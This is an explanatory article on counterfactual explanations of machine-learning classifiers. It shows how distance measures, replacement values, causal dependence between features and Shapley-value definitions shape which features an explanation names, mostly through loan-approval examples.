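# Choosing which features to change in counterfactual explanations of classifiers

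## What a counterfactual explanation is and why the choice of features matters

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a classifier to give a different result. A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Most classifiers learn to do this from past examples. A classifier's features are the variables it takes as input, which for a loan might be income, existing debt and age. For a photograph or a text, a feature is an attribute, such as whether the person in the picture wears glasses.

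Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works. Wachter and colleagues hoped that people could use such statements to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

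Their example names a single feature, which makes the matter look simpler than it usually is. Suppose a lender's classifier approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least £30,000. It refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. She would have got the loan with an income of £40,000. She would also have got it with no debt, or with an income of £35,000 and a debt of £5,000. All three statements correctly explain the refusal, but she will draw different lessons from them. After the first she may ask for a raise, and after the second she may sell her car to pay off her debt.

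On a graph of income against debt, the applicant is a point and the lender's rule is a straight line, called the decision boundary. The classifier approves applicants on one side of the line and refuses those on the other. To explain the refusal, we pick one of the infinitely many points on the approving side and report how it differs from the applicant's point.

A flip set is a set of features whose change alters the decision, while changing only some of them does not. The definition comes from Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, who state it formally. Let $C(I)$ be the decision for an input $I$, and let $I'(E)$ be the same input after every feature in the set $E$ has moved to a replacement value fixed in advance, such as the population average. Then $E$ is a flip set if

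$$C(I'(E)) \neq C(I) \quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E')) = C(I)\ \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E.$$

The first condition requires the change to work, and the second excludes unnecessary features. Which sets qualify depends on the replacement values. If they are £40,000 for income and £0 for debt, the refused applicant has two flip sets, income alone and debt alone, and the pair is not a flip set because either change is enough by itself. If they are £35,000 and £5,000, only the pair works. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a credit refusal that has three flip sets when the replacements are average values: the loan amount, the applicant's income, and the upper and lower ends of the applicant's credit-score range together.

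### The optimisation problem

Wachter and colleagues turned the picking of a point into a calculation:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, a list of feature values, and $x'$ is a candidate counterfactual. The model, which stays fixed, outputs $f(x')$ for the candidate, and $y'$ is the output that the explanation should reach. The squared difference between $f(x')$ and $y'$ grows as the candidate's output moves away from the target, and $d(x, x')$ measures how far the candidate is from the original input. The "arg min" is the $x'$ that makes the total smallest. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the target. The program solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

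For a yes-or-no decision the problem has a plainer form, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write in roughly this way:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x') \neq h(x),\quad x' \in P$$

The classifier's decision is now written $h$, and $P$ is an optional set of plausible inputs, such as those that resemble people in the lender's records. *ACE* (2025) introduces a newer search method but starts from the same problem, and it describes the solution as the closest point on the decision boundary.

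The features to change are whichever ones differ between $x$ and $x'$, and neither formula has a symbol for them. Once the classifier and the applicant are given, only the distance and the constraints can affect which features change.

The refused loan shows that the choice of distance affects which features an explanation names. The applicant has to close a gap of £10,000. With ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest change splits the gap evenly. Moving income and debt by £5,000 each gives a distance of about £7,070, against £10,000 for moving either alone, so the explanation names both features. With the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the separate changes, every split gives exactly £10,000. The problem then has no single answer, and which features the applicant reads about depends on where the search started. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations*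 (2025) states more generally that straight-line distance encourages small changes to all features, while the $L_1$ distance suits explanations that change few.

Wachter and colleagues recommended an $L_1$ distance that divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values usually vary:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

If that deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, raising income counts as a distance of 1 and clearing the debt as a distance of 2, so raising income becomes the smaller change. No scaling is neutral. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the units of different features rarely map onto one another in a meaningful way.

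In 2017 Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on one small neural network. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score in the entrance exam. The output was a number rather than a category, but the search works in the same way. They asked what would have given each student an exactly average prediction. For one white student with a below-average prediction, the answers were these:

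| Distance | Grade-point average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (student's actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared straight-line, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared straight-line, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| $L_1$, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Every row has the same student and the same network. Under the first distance, the explanation is mostly about grades and requires an average that no student could have, while under the last it is only about the exam. The two black students in the same table got explanations that also changed their race to white, so race did affect the predictions, but the white student could not learn this from any of the three explanations. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from an explanation is no evidence that it was irrelevant. Later methods still involve a choice between explanations. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues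 (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name, note that one prediction can have several equally good explanations, and they argue for showing people a set of them.

The constraints also affect which features an explanation changes. If a lender rules out any explanation that makes the applicant younger, age can never appear, however strongly it affects the decision. Such limits are central to recourse, the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) restricts the search to changes a person could make. Its hypothetical applicant can cut five credit cards to three, reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. (The paper calls this list of alternatives a "flipset", whereas a flip set as defined above is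 a single set of features.) Karimi and colleagues distinguish feasibility, whether the person can carry out the change, from plausibility, whether the resulting input is realistic. A higher credit score is plausible because other applicants have one, but nobody can act on a credit score directly.

### Causes, correlates and the act of setting a value

The optimisation treats each feature as a number that can move by itself. In an applicant's life income and debt have causes, some of them shared, and to describe this one needs a few terms from causal modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines them with diagrams of arrows. An arrow means that one variable is a direct cause of another, so that changing the first makes some difference to the second by a route that passes through no other variable in the diagram:

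salary → savings

A common cause, or confounder, has arrows to two other variables:

income ← job loss → debt

Losing a job lowers income and tends to increase debt, so low income and high debt will appear together in the lender's records even if neither affects the other.

A common effect, or collider, has the arrows the other way round:

income → approval ← guarantor

Suppose half of all applicants have a high income and half have a guarantor, with no connection between the two, and the lender approves anyone who has at least one. Among approved customers, everyone with a low income has a guarantor, but only half of those with a high income do. Income and having a guarantor are independent among applicants but dependent among approved customers, because both cause approval and the records include only people who were approved. If the lender trains its next classifier on approved customers,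 the training data will contain this dependence.

Both diagrams produce spurious dependence, a statistical association between two variables that does not come from one causing the other.

Arrows show which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds that. It is a set of equations that state how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Karimi and colleagues use a model with two equations:

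$$\text{salary} := U_1, \qquad \text{balance} := 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U_2$$

People in this model save 30% of their salary, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ stand for everything else that affects salary and bank balance. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 must have a $U_2$ of $2,500. Setting a variable means replacing its equation with the chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If this person's salary is set to $85,000, the balance rises to $28,000. If the balance is set to $30,000, perhaps with money from a relative, the salary stays at $75,000.

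Observing a value is another matter. Someone who merely turns out to have a high balance probably has a high salary too, because salary is one of the things that produce high balances. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains about the smallest example in which the two come apart. A hidden variable $U$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and both $X$ and $Y$ copy it. Then

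$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1, \qquad \Pr(Y=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(X=1)) = p,$$

where "do" marks a value that someone has set. Seeing $X = 1$ reveals that $U$ is 1, and so $Y$ must be 1 as well. Setting $X$ to 1 cuts its link to $U$ and leaves $Y$ as it was. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) traces the gap to a single factor, $\Pr(x \mid u)/\Pr(x)$, which enters the average over the common cause when one observes and drops out when one sets. With $p$ at one half, observing $X = 1$ doubles the weight on $U = 1$ and removes all weight from $U = 0$.

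Setting a person's salary in the world is a real-world change, and their balance changes as a result. Editing one number on the application form, such as the salary, and running the classifier again is an input change. It is even narrower, because the balance on the form stays the same.

### Two failures

Dependence between features can spoil a choice of explanations in two ways, and the first is repetition. In *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, a survey of the field, Guidotti notes that three explanations naming yearly incomes of $15,000, $15,100 and $14,800 are less useful than three naming a higher income, owning a car, and paying off other debts. This repetition is easy to spot because the same feature appears each time. It is harder to spot when the features have different names. If the form asks for both annual salary and monthly take-home pay, a search can return one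 explanation for each, and the applicant seems to have two options when she has one. Repetition can also occur within a single flip set. In the example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the two ends of the credit-score range count as two features, though they record nearly the same fact.

The second failure is to read a correlate as a cause. Take the savings account in the example from Ustun and colleagues, and suppose that a steady job leads people both to open such accounts and to repay their loans:

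savings account ← steady job → repayment

A classifier trained on past customers may well use a savings account as a sign of a good borrower. "With a savings account you would have got the loan" is then a true statement about the prediction, which is the classifier's output. A reader can easily take it as a statement about the outcome, which is whether the applicant repays, and conclude that having an account makes people repay. Under the diagram, having an account does not affect repayment, so an applicant who opens an empty one changes the prediction but is exactly as likely to repay as before.

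Most methods do little to prevent either failure. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) and *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) both report that many or most existing methods treat features as independent, and that their suggestions are often unrealistic as a result. This claim helps justify the methods both papers propose, which model the dependencies between features. But Dandl and colleagues, whose own package leaves out causal relations, also say that most methods ignore them.

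Wachter and colleagues knowingly assumed that features are independent, and they defended the assumption in two ways. First, people can use an explanation to check their file for mistakes, and it is reasonable to treat a wrong entry under income as unrelated to a wrong entry under debt. Second, they doubted that companies could build an accurate causal model of features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, let alone explain it to the public. This doubt is still reasonable, since the true causal structure is rarely known. But the first defence applies only to readers who want to audit their data. For those who want to know what to do next, Dandl and colleagues consider explanations that ignore causal relations generally unsuitable, though such explanations may still hint at a direction.

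## Decide whether the question is about the model or the world

Two refused applicants may both ask what would have changed the lender's decision but mean different things. One suspects a mistake in her file and wants to know how the classifier treats the numbers on the form. The other is planning for next year and wants to know whether he would get the loan if he took a better-paid job, which may change his income, savings and chances of repaying together. A feature that answers her question can be useless to him, so choosing the question has to come before searching for features.

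### Inputs cause the prediction

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a person's true features from the values that somebody plugs into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, because the lender copies one from the other:

true income → income on the form → prediction

An input change cuts the first arrow.

Within the computer, a classifier's inputs always cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the world. For example, a classifier might use a patient's temperature to predict whether the patient has flu. Flu causes the patient's fever, but the temperature reading causes the prediction. Entering a lower reading may change the prediction from "flu" to "no flu", but it doesn't change whether the patient has flu.

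This makes questions about the model comparatively easy. Anyone who can run the classifier can find out what an input does, without knowing how the true features affect one another. Suppose we set the inputs in a set $T$ to chosen values $x_T$ and let the remaining inputs, $X_{\bar T}$, vary as they do in the population. The expected value of the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

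The right-hand side draws the remaining inputs from their marginal distribution, that is, from everybody. The rival approach draws them from the conditional distribution, so it uses only people who have the values $x_T$.

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a small example. Two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For instance, $x_1$ might record whether an applicant's annual salary exceeds £36,000, and $x_2$ whether the monthly salary exceeds £3,000. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. How much credit should $x_2$ get when both features are 1 and the prediction is 1?

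Janzing and colleagues measure credit with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Computing it means revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed.

| Features revealed | Expected prediction (conditional) | Expected prediction (marginal) |
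|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With the conditional distribution, revealing $x_2$ first raises the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1, because everyone with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$. Revealing it second adds nothing. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4. This equals the value of $x_1$, even though the model uses only $x_1$. With the marginal distribution, revealing $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so its value is 0 and $x_1$ gets the whole 1/2.

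Counterfactual explanations based on input changes agree with the marginal answer. Changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0 never alters the prediction, so the only flip set is $x_1$ alone. Yet observing $x_2$ is enough to predict the decision perfectly. An analyst who had only the lender's records and could not run the classifier could not tell which of the two features it uses.

The conditional view can still enter a counterfactual explanation through the constraints. If the search considers only plausible inputs, the only one with the other prediction is $(0, 0)$, and an explanation that lists its differences from $(1, 1)$ includes both features. The definition of a flip set would again exclude $x_2$, but only if somebody tests the input $(0, 1)$, which no real applicant has.

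### The case for respecting dependence

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that methods which assume independent features "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They were criticizing Kernel SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. Its inventors had defined the expected prediction with the conditional distribution, but they found this hard to estimate and approximated it with the marginal distribution. Aas and colleagues replaced that approximation with better estimates of the conditional distribution. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal distribution was the right one to use and that replacing it was a mistake.

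The conditional definition makes sense because, when someone knows only part of an applicant's record, the conditional expectation is the estimate of the prediction for the full record with the smallest expected squared error. It takes into account what can be inferred from the known features, such as an applicant's annual salary from their monthly salary.

Another objection to the marginal approach is that it feeds the model unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these inputs for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. Input changes in counterfactual explanations have the same problem. If a search lowers an applicant's age to 20 and leaves 30 years of employment on the form, the classifier will still return a decision, but that decision may only reflect how the model happened to extrapolate.

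But two models sometimes differ only on such inputs. Suppose one lender's classifier uses annual salary and another's uses monthly salary. They agree on every correctly completed form, so no explanation confined to realistic inputs can distinguish them. They disagree when a clerk mistypes one of the two figures. An auditor should care about that difference, but a researcher who wants to know what kind of people get loans can ignore it.

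In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) therefore base the choice on the purpose of the explanation, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the company LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking.

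This result was close to guaranteed. For a linear score with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its mean. The numerical tests that Janzing and colleagues ran in 2019 have the same weakness, because they compared both kinds of Shapley value on linear models with $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ and found the marginal kind closer. Such tests confirm that conditional values can point people to features the model barely uses, but not that this is a fault for every purpose.

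The other experiment by Chen and colleagues used gene activity in patients with a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped for a correlated one. This is what a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment wants. But the simulated response had no hidden common cause with the genes. If it had, conditional values would have given credit just as readily to genes that were only correlated with the response.

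As a compromise, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each Shapley value into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from dependence between features, and reports both. An equivalent counterfactual explanation would list the features that flip the decision and, separately, the others that usually differ along with them.

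### Three questions about a feature

The dispute about Shapley values concerns the prediction. Much of the confusion in practice comes from the outcome, which neither side's formula mentions. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Does the model use the feature?
2. Is the feature associated with the outcome?
3. Does changing the feature in the world change the outcome?

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define what a "no" means for each of these questions. The model does not use feature $j$ if its output $f(x)$ can be written as $g(x_{-j})$ for every input, where $x_{-j}$ is the input without feature $j$. The feature is not associated with the outcome $Y$ if the two are statistically independent. Changing the feature has no effect on $Y$ if $\Pr(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x))$ is the same for every value $x$.

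All eight combinations of answers can occur. In these examples the outcome is whether a customer repays a loan.

| Model uses it | Associated with outcome | Changing it changes outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Income |
| yes | yes | no | A savings account that merely signals a steady job |
| yes | no | yes | Payment reminders, which help but go mostly to risky customers |
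| yes | no | no | The month of application, used only to correct reported incomes for seasonal bonuses (a suppressor) |
| no | yes | yes | A training course that raises income, if the model reads income and ignores the course |
| no | yes | no | A safety deposit box, if the model reads savings and ignores the box |
| no | no | yes | The same payment reminders, if the model ignores them |
| no | no | no | The last digit of the case number |

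Reminders can raise repayment in every risk group and still show no overall association with it. Suppose low-risk customers repay 80% of the time without reminders and 90% with them, while high-risk customers repay 40% of the time without and 60% with. If two-thirds of the customers who get reminders are high-risk, compared with a quarter of those who don't, customers with and without reminders both repay 70% of the time. A model that also has risk group as an input will still use the reminders. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but partial cancellation is common wherever people direct help to those who need it.

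A feature that affects some of a model's decisions may have no effect on the decision about a particular person. If a lender's rule considers debt only when income is below £50,000, someone who earns £90,000 cannot change the lender's decision by changing the debt on her form. Raskutti and colleagues therefore distinguish a global from a local version of the first question. A counterfactual explanation of a single decision depends on how the model behaves around that person's input.

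They also prove when different answers must agree. If someone assigns a feature at random, as in a clinical trial, its association with the outcome matches its effect on the outcome. The model's use of a feature matches the information that the feature adds to all the others if, among other conditions, the model's function determines the outcome exactly and no feature can be worked out from the rest. Lending usually meets neither set of conditions, because nobody assigns incomes at random, repayment depends partly on luck, and a monthly salary can be worked out from an annual one.

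Their 2026 simulations show how methods give different results when these conditions fail. In one artificial data set, each feature that produced the response was highly correlated with another that did not affect it. Plain correlation credited these extra features, but the lasso did not. In another data set, the features formed causal chains, and only the last link acted directly on the response. Correlation and a Shapley method based on prediction error also credited the earlier links. This is a mistake if the question is which features the model uses, but correct if the question is which features would change the response if someone intervened on them.

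In *Position*, Karimi (2026) goes further and argues that explainable AI as a whole is "causality in disguise". Explaining why most successful applicants are male requires a causal model of the world, while explaining how the classifier weighs its inputs requires one of the classifier. Karimi proves that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete answers to six standard questions about data, models and decisions. The necessity result shows less than it seems to, because it assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions and defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives. Not every user needs all six answers, either. Someone who only wants to know what the classifier would have returned for a different form can run the classifier on that form.

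### Which features to change for which purpose

To debug a classifier, a developer changes its input features, including those that no person could alter. The developer looks for features that flip decisions but have no effect on the outcome, like the savings account in the table. If the lender later gives every applicant a free account, having one will no longer indicate a steady job, but the classifier will still count it in the applicant's favor.

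Changing an input can show that the model relies on a feature, but whether it should is a question about the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) work out when the same test can answer both questions. They give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that, under four conditions, the average effect of switching an input is non-zero for direct causes of the outcome and zero for all other features. The conditions are that there are no unobserved variables, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and no effects in the data cancel out by coincidence.

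In their 2024 experiments on artificial data, agreement between the two was close to 100% when the conditions held. It dropped to between 80% and 86% when the data lacked two direct causes that had no link to any recorded feature, and to between 69% and 74% when it lacked six. On simulated car insurance data, they compared a logistic regression with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Both were 98.6% accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. The regression's six most influential inputs all concerned damage to the car or theft, which are direct causes of the cost it predicted. The forest's fourth and fifth most influential inputs concerned accident severity, which is not a direct cause.

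Cheng and colleagues also report agreement of 84% to 99% for data with some kinds of hidden variable, but in those cases they count a stand-in for a hidden cause as a success. The 2026 simulations by Raskutti and colleagues include a data set in which every relevant feature is such a stand-in, a noisy reading of a hidden cause. The model uses all of these features, and all are associated with the outcome, but changing them in the world would not change the outcome. A stand-in may be acceptable for debugging, since it carries real information, but it is worthless as advice to a person.

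A counterfactual used to contest a decision should change the disputed entries. If the lender recorded a debt that the applicant had already paid, she should ask what the decision would be with that entry corrected and everything else unchanged. Wachter and colleagues' assumption that features are independent is harmless here.

A complaint about discrimination is harder to assess if the classifier never receives the protected characteristic. If race is not an input, changing it cannot flip a decision, yet the classifier may reconstruct it from postcode and employer. The conditional approach can help detect this. In 2020 Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using American health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but its conditional Shapley values were still nonzero because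 it correlates with features that were. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for hidden reliance on an excluded sensitive feature in the same way, though an ordinary correlation analysis can also find it. Raskutti and colleagues give a sharper test, which checks whether a feature carries information about the protected characteristic beyond what all the other features carry. The features that pass are the ones to change on the form to see whether the decision flips. However, two features that both reveal race can each fail the test if they carry the same information about it, so such features need testing as a group.

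For recourse, the features to change are properties of the person, and the values on the form change only as a result. The right feature to name can therefore be one that the classifier ignores. The training course in the table appears in no flip set, but taking it raises income, and the higher income may flip the decision. Some authors also want recourse to recommend only actions that affect causes of the outcome, which would rule out the savings account.

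Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives definitions that make explicit what stays fixed. His lender approves a loan if

$$\text{income} + 5 \times \text{savings} > 225{,}000,$$

and savings follow income as in the model from Karimi and colleagues: 30% of income, plus an initial deposit. The same person, with $75,000 in income and $25,000 in savings, reaches only 200,000. Three kinds of counterfactual dependence give different accounts of what a raise would do:

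- **Direct** dependence changes the income and holds every other feature at its actual value. The applicant needs just over $100,000. This is an input change.
- **Standard** dependence changes the income and lets the other features respond. Just over $85,000 is enough, because savings rise to $28,000. This is a real-world change.
- Dependence **with a witness** holds a chosen set of features fixed, which Beckers calls the witness, and lets the rest respond. If the applicant has promised any extra savings to a relative, savings belong in the witness, and the figure is again just over $100,000.

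An applicant who hears that an income of $85,000 is enough may conclude that savings do not matter, spend some of them, and be refused again. Beckers therefore requires an explanation to name the features that nobody may interfere with. A complete explanation would tell the applicant that an income just over $85,000 would have been enough, provided that savings had still depended on income and deposit in the same way.

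Beckers proves that the three kinds of dependence coincide if no feature causes another. He calls this condition "Independence", but it allows features to be correlated. For example, income and debt satisfy it if they are correlated only because job loss affects both. The converse of the theorem is false. If income affects whether people rent a safety deposit box and the classifier ignores the box, the condition fails, but direct and standard dependence on income still agree.

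Before giving advice about a feature, one should ask whether changing it would change any other feature the classifier uses. If not, an ordinary search over input changes also gives the right answer for recourse. If so, the standard version requires the equations that connect the features. Beckers assumes these are known perfectly, which Karimi concedes is rare. A lender without them can still report the direct version and say what it holds fixed, as in "with the same savings, an income just over $100,000". In this example, a smaller raise would be enough, because a raise also increases savings. But if the better-paid job required a car bought on credit, and the lender's rule counted debt, an income stated this way would be too low.

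## Find the smallest sets of features that flip the decision

Flip sets are the natural candidates for a question about the model. Testing whether a set meets the definition from Fernández-Loría and colleagues means changing its features to their replacement values, running the classifier, and repeating this for every smaller set inside it.

A program can test every set when there are few features, since twelve features form only 4,095 sets. But each extra feature doubles the number of sets, and one model in the same paper had 10,822 features, one for each Facebook page that a user might have "Liked". Fernández-Loría and Provost's group therefore adapted an earlier search method for document classifiers. It tries the most promising sets first.

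### The search, step by step

The search needs a score on which the decision is based, such as the predicted probability of default. It keeps a list of feature sets to try, which starts with only the empty set.

1. Take the set that brings the score closest to a different decision, and run the classifier with its features replaced.
2. If the decision stays the same, add each remaining feature to the set in turn. Put the resulting sets on the list, except any that contain a flip set already found.
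3. If the decision changes, test every smaller set inside this one and record the smallest that also changes it.
4. Stop when the list is empty or after a fixed number of rounds, 30 by default.

The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, which leaves her £10,000 short of approval. The replacement values are £35,000 for income and £5,000 for debt. The program starts with no features replaced, then lists income alone and debt alone, each of which would leave her £5,000 short. It tries income, which fails, and adds the pair to the list. It tries the pair next because replacing both features closes the gap, and the decision flips. The program records the pair because neither feature flips the decision alone. It then tries debt, which also fails and can only be extended to the pair already found.

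Step 3 has to test all the smaller sets, not just those with one feature fewer. Suppose a decision flips whenever an odd number of features changes. Changing three features then flips it, and changing only two of them doesn't, but changing any one of them does.

The search can miss flip sets. If two features matter only in combination, changing one alone doesn't affect the score, so the pair may still be far down the list when the rounds run out. Users can also give each feature a cost, and the search then ranks sets by the change in score per unit of cost. Fernández-Loría's group give the example of a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack. "You would not have received this warning if you were a woman" may be the shortest explanation, but he can't act on it. Giving gender an infinite cost rules out that explanation and lets the search return longer ones about daily habits.

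### Importance weights do not reveal flip sets

It is tempting to skip the search and change whichever features have the highest importance weights. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show why this fails, using three features that all equal 1 and have a replacement value of 0. The decision is "yes" if the following score is at least 1:

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The score is 22, and the Shapley values of the three features are 6, 6 and 10. $A_3$ has the largest Shapley value, yet it never affects the decision. If $A_1$ or $A_2$ is 1, the score is at least 1 even without $A_3$, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever $A_3$ is. The only flip set is $\{A_1, A_2\}$.

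One can repair this case by computing Shapley values for the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, which gives $A_3$ a weight of 0. But three quite different rules then have the same weights:

| Score (the decision is "yes" at 1 or more) | Weights of $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ | Flip sets |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together |
| $A_1A_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ alone; $A_2$ alone |
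| $(A_1 + A_2)(1 - A_3) + A_1A_2(3A_3 - 2)$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ alone; $A_2$ alone; $A_3$ alone |

Under the last rule, replacing $A_3$ flips the decision. Its weight is still 0, because revealing the features in some orders makes $A_3$ push towards "yes" and revealing them in others makes it push towards "no", and these effects cancel out.

The same thing happened in 2020, when the group trained a logistic regression on real loan records from LendingClub and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and the income change. Either change alone was enough for approval, and each feature had a weight of 0.5. When they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

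### Two meanings of "smallest"

A flip set is minimal by inclusion, which means that it contains no smaller set that would also flip the decision. A set is minimal by number if no other set that flips the decision has fewer features. Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, defines both and gives an example with three yes-or-no features. The original input is $(0, 1, 1)$, and the classifier gives it the label 1. These are the seven ways to alter it:

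| Altered input | Features changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | $F_1$ | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | $F_2$ | **0** |
| (0, 1, 0) | $F_3$ | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | $F_1, F_2$ | **0** |
| (1, 1, 0) | $F_1, F_3$ | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | $F_2, F_3$ | **0** |
| (1, 0, 0) | $F_1, F_2, F_3$ | 1 |

Three altered inputs have a different label, but two of them include an unnecessary change. Only the change to $F_2$ alone is minimal in both senses. The last row shows that adding changes can also undo a flip.

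The two meanings come apart in one of the loan refusals from 2020. The applicant had asked for $28,000, and with average values as replacements there were six flip sets:

- the loan amount
- income and the lower end of the credit-score range
- income and the upper end of the credit-score range
- income and the length of the credit history
- income and the monthly instalment
- income, the unpaid credit-card balance and the share of the credit limit in use

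All six are minimal by inclusion, but only the first is minimal by number. Bertossi focuses on explanations that are minimal by number, and also scores each feature by its "responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest flip set that contains it. The loan amount scores 1, income 1/2 and the credit-card balance 1/3.

The explanation with the fewest features doesn't help an applicant who needs the full $28,000. It also leaves out income, which appears in every other flip set. It is therefore better to collect the sets that are minimal by inclusion, then choose among them with the number of features as one consideration.

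The list of flip sets still depends on the replacement values. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacing each value with what a regression based on approved applicants predicted from the applicant's other features. This reduced the six flip sets to one, which contained only income. The loan amount was $16,122 above the average but only $123 above the prediction, so changing it to the predicted value made little difference.

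### How units and distances change the answer

If a program looks for the closest counterfactual instead of testing fixed replacements, the distance picks the features. A small model from Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, shows how easily that choice can change. The model answers "yes" if

$$0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5,$$

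where both features lie between 0 and 1. If both are 1, the sum is 0.55, so it has to fall by just over 0.05. Lowering $x_1$ by about 0.11 is enough, and so is lowering $x_2$ by about 0.50.

Now suppose that somebody records $x_1$ in units a tenth of the size, as when centimetres become millimetres. Its value goes from 1 to 10 and its coefficient from 0.45 to 0.045. The model still gives everyone the same answer, but the closest counterfactual changes:

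| What the search minimises | Original units | Smaller units for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes ($L_1$) | $x_1$ by 0.11 | $x_2$ by 0.50 |
| Straight-line distance | $x_1$ by 0.11 and $x_2$ by 0.02 | $x_1$ by 0.19 and $x_2$ by 0.42 |
| Largest single change ($L_\infty$) | both by 0.09 | both by 0.34 |
| Number of features changed ($L_0$) | either one | either one |

With the $L_1$ distance, the explanation switches from one feature to the other. With the straight-line distance or the $L_\infty$ distance, it includes both features, although changing either one would flip the decision. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the $L_\infty$ distance as a limit on the maximum change. Counting the changed features doesn't depend on units, but here it produces a tie, and it treats a tiny change the same as an enormous one. Some searches therefore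 minimise the $L_1$ distance plus a penalty for each feature changed.

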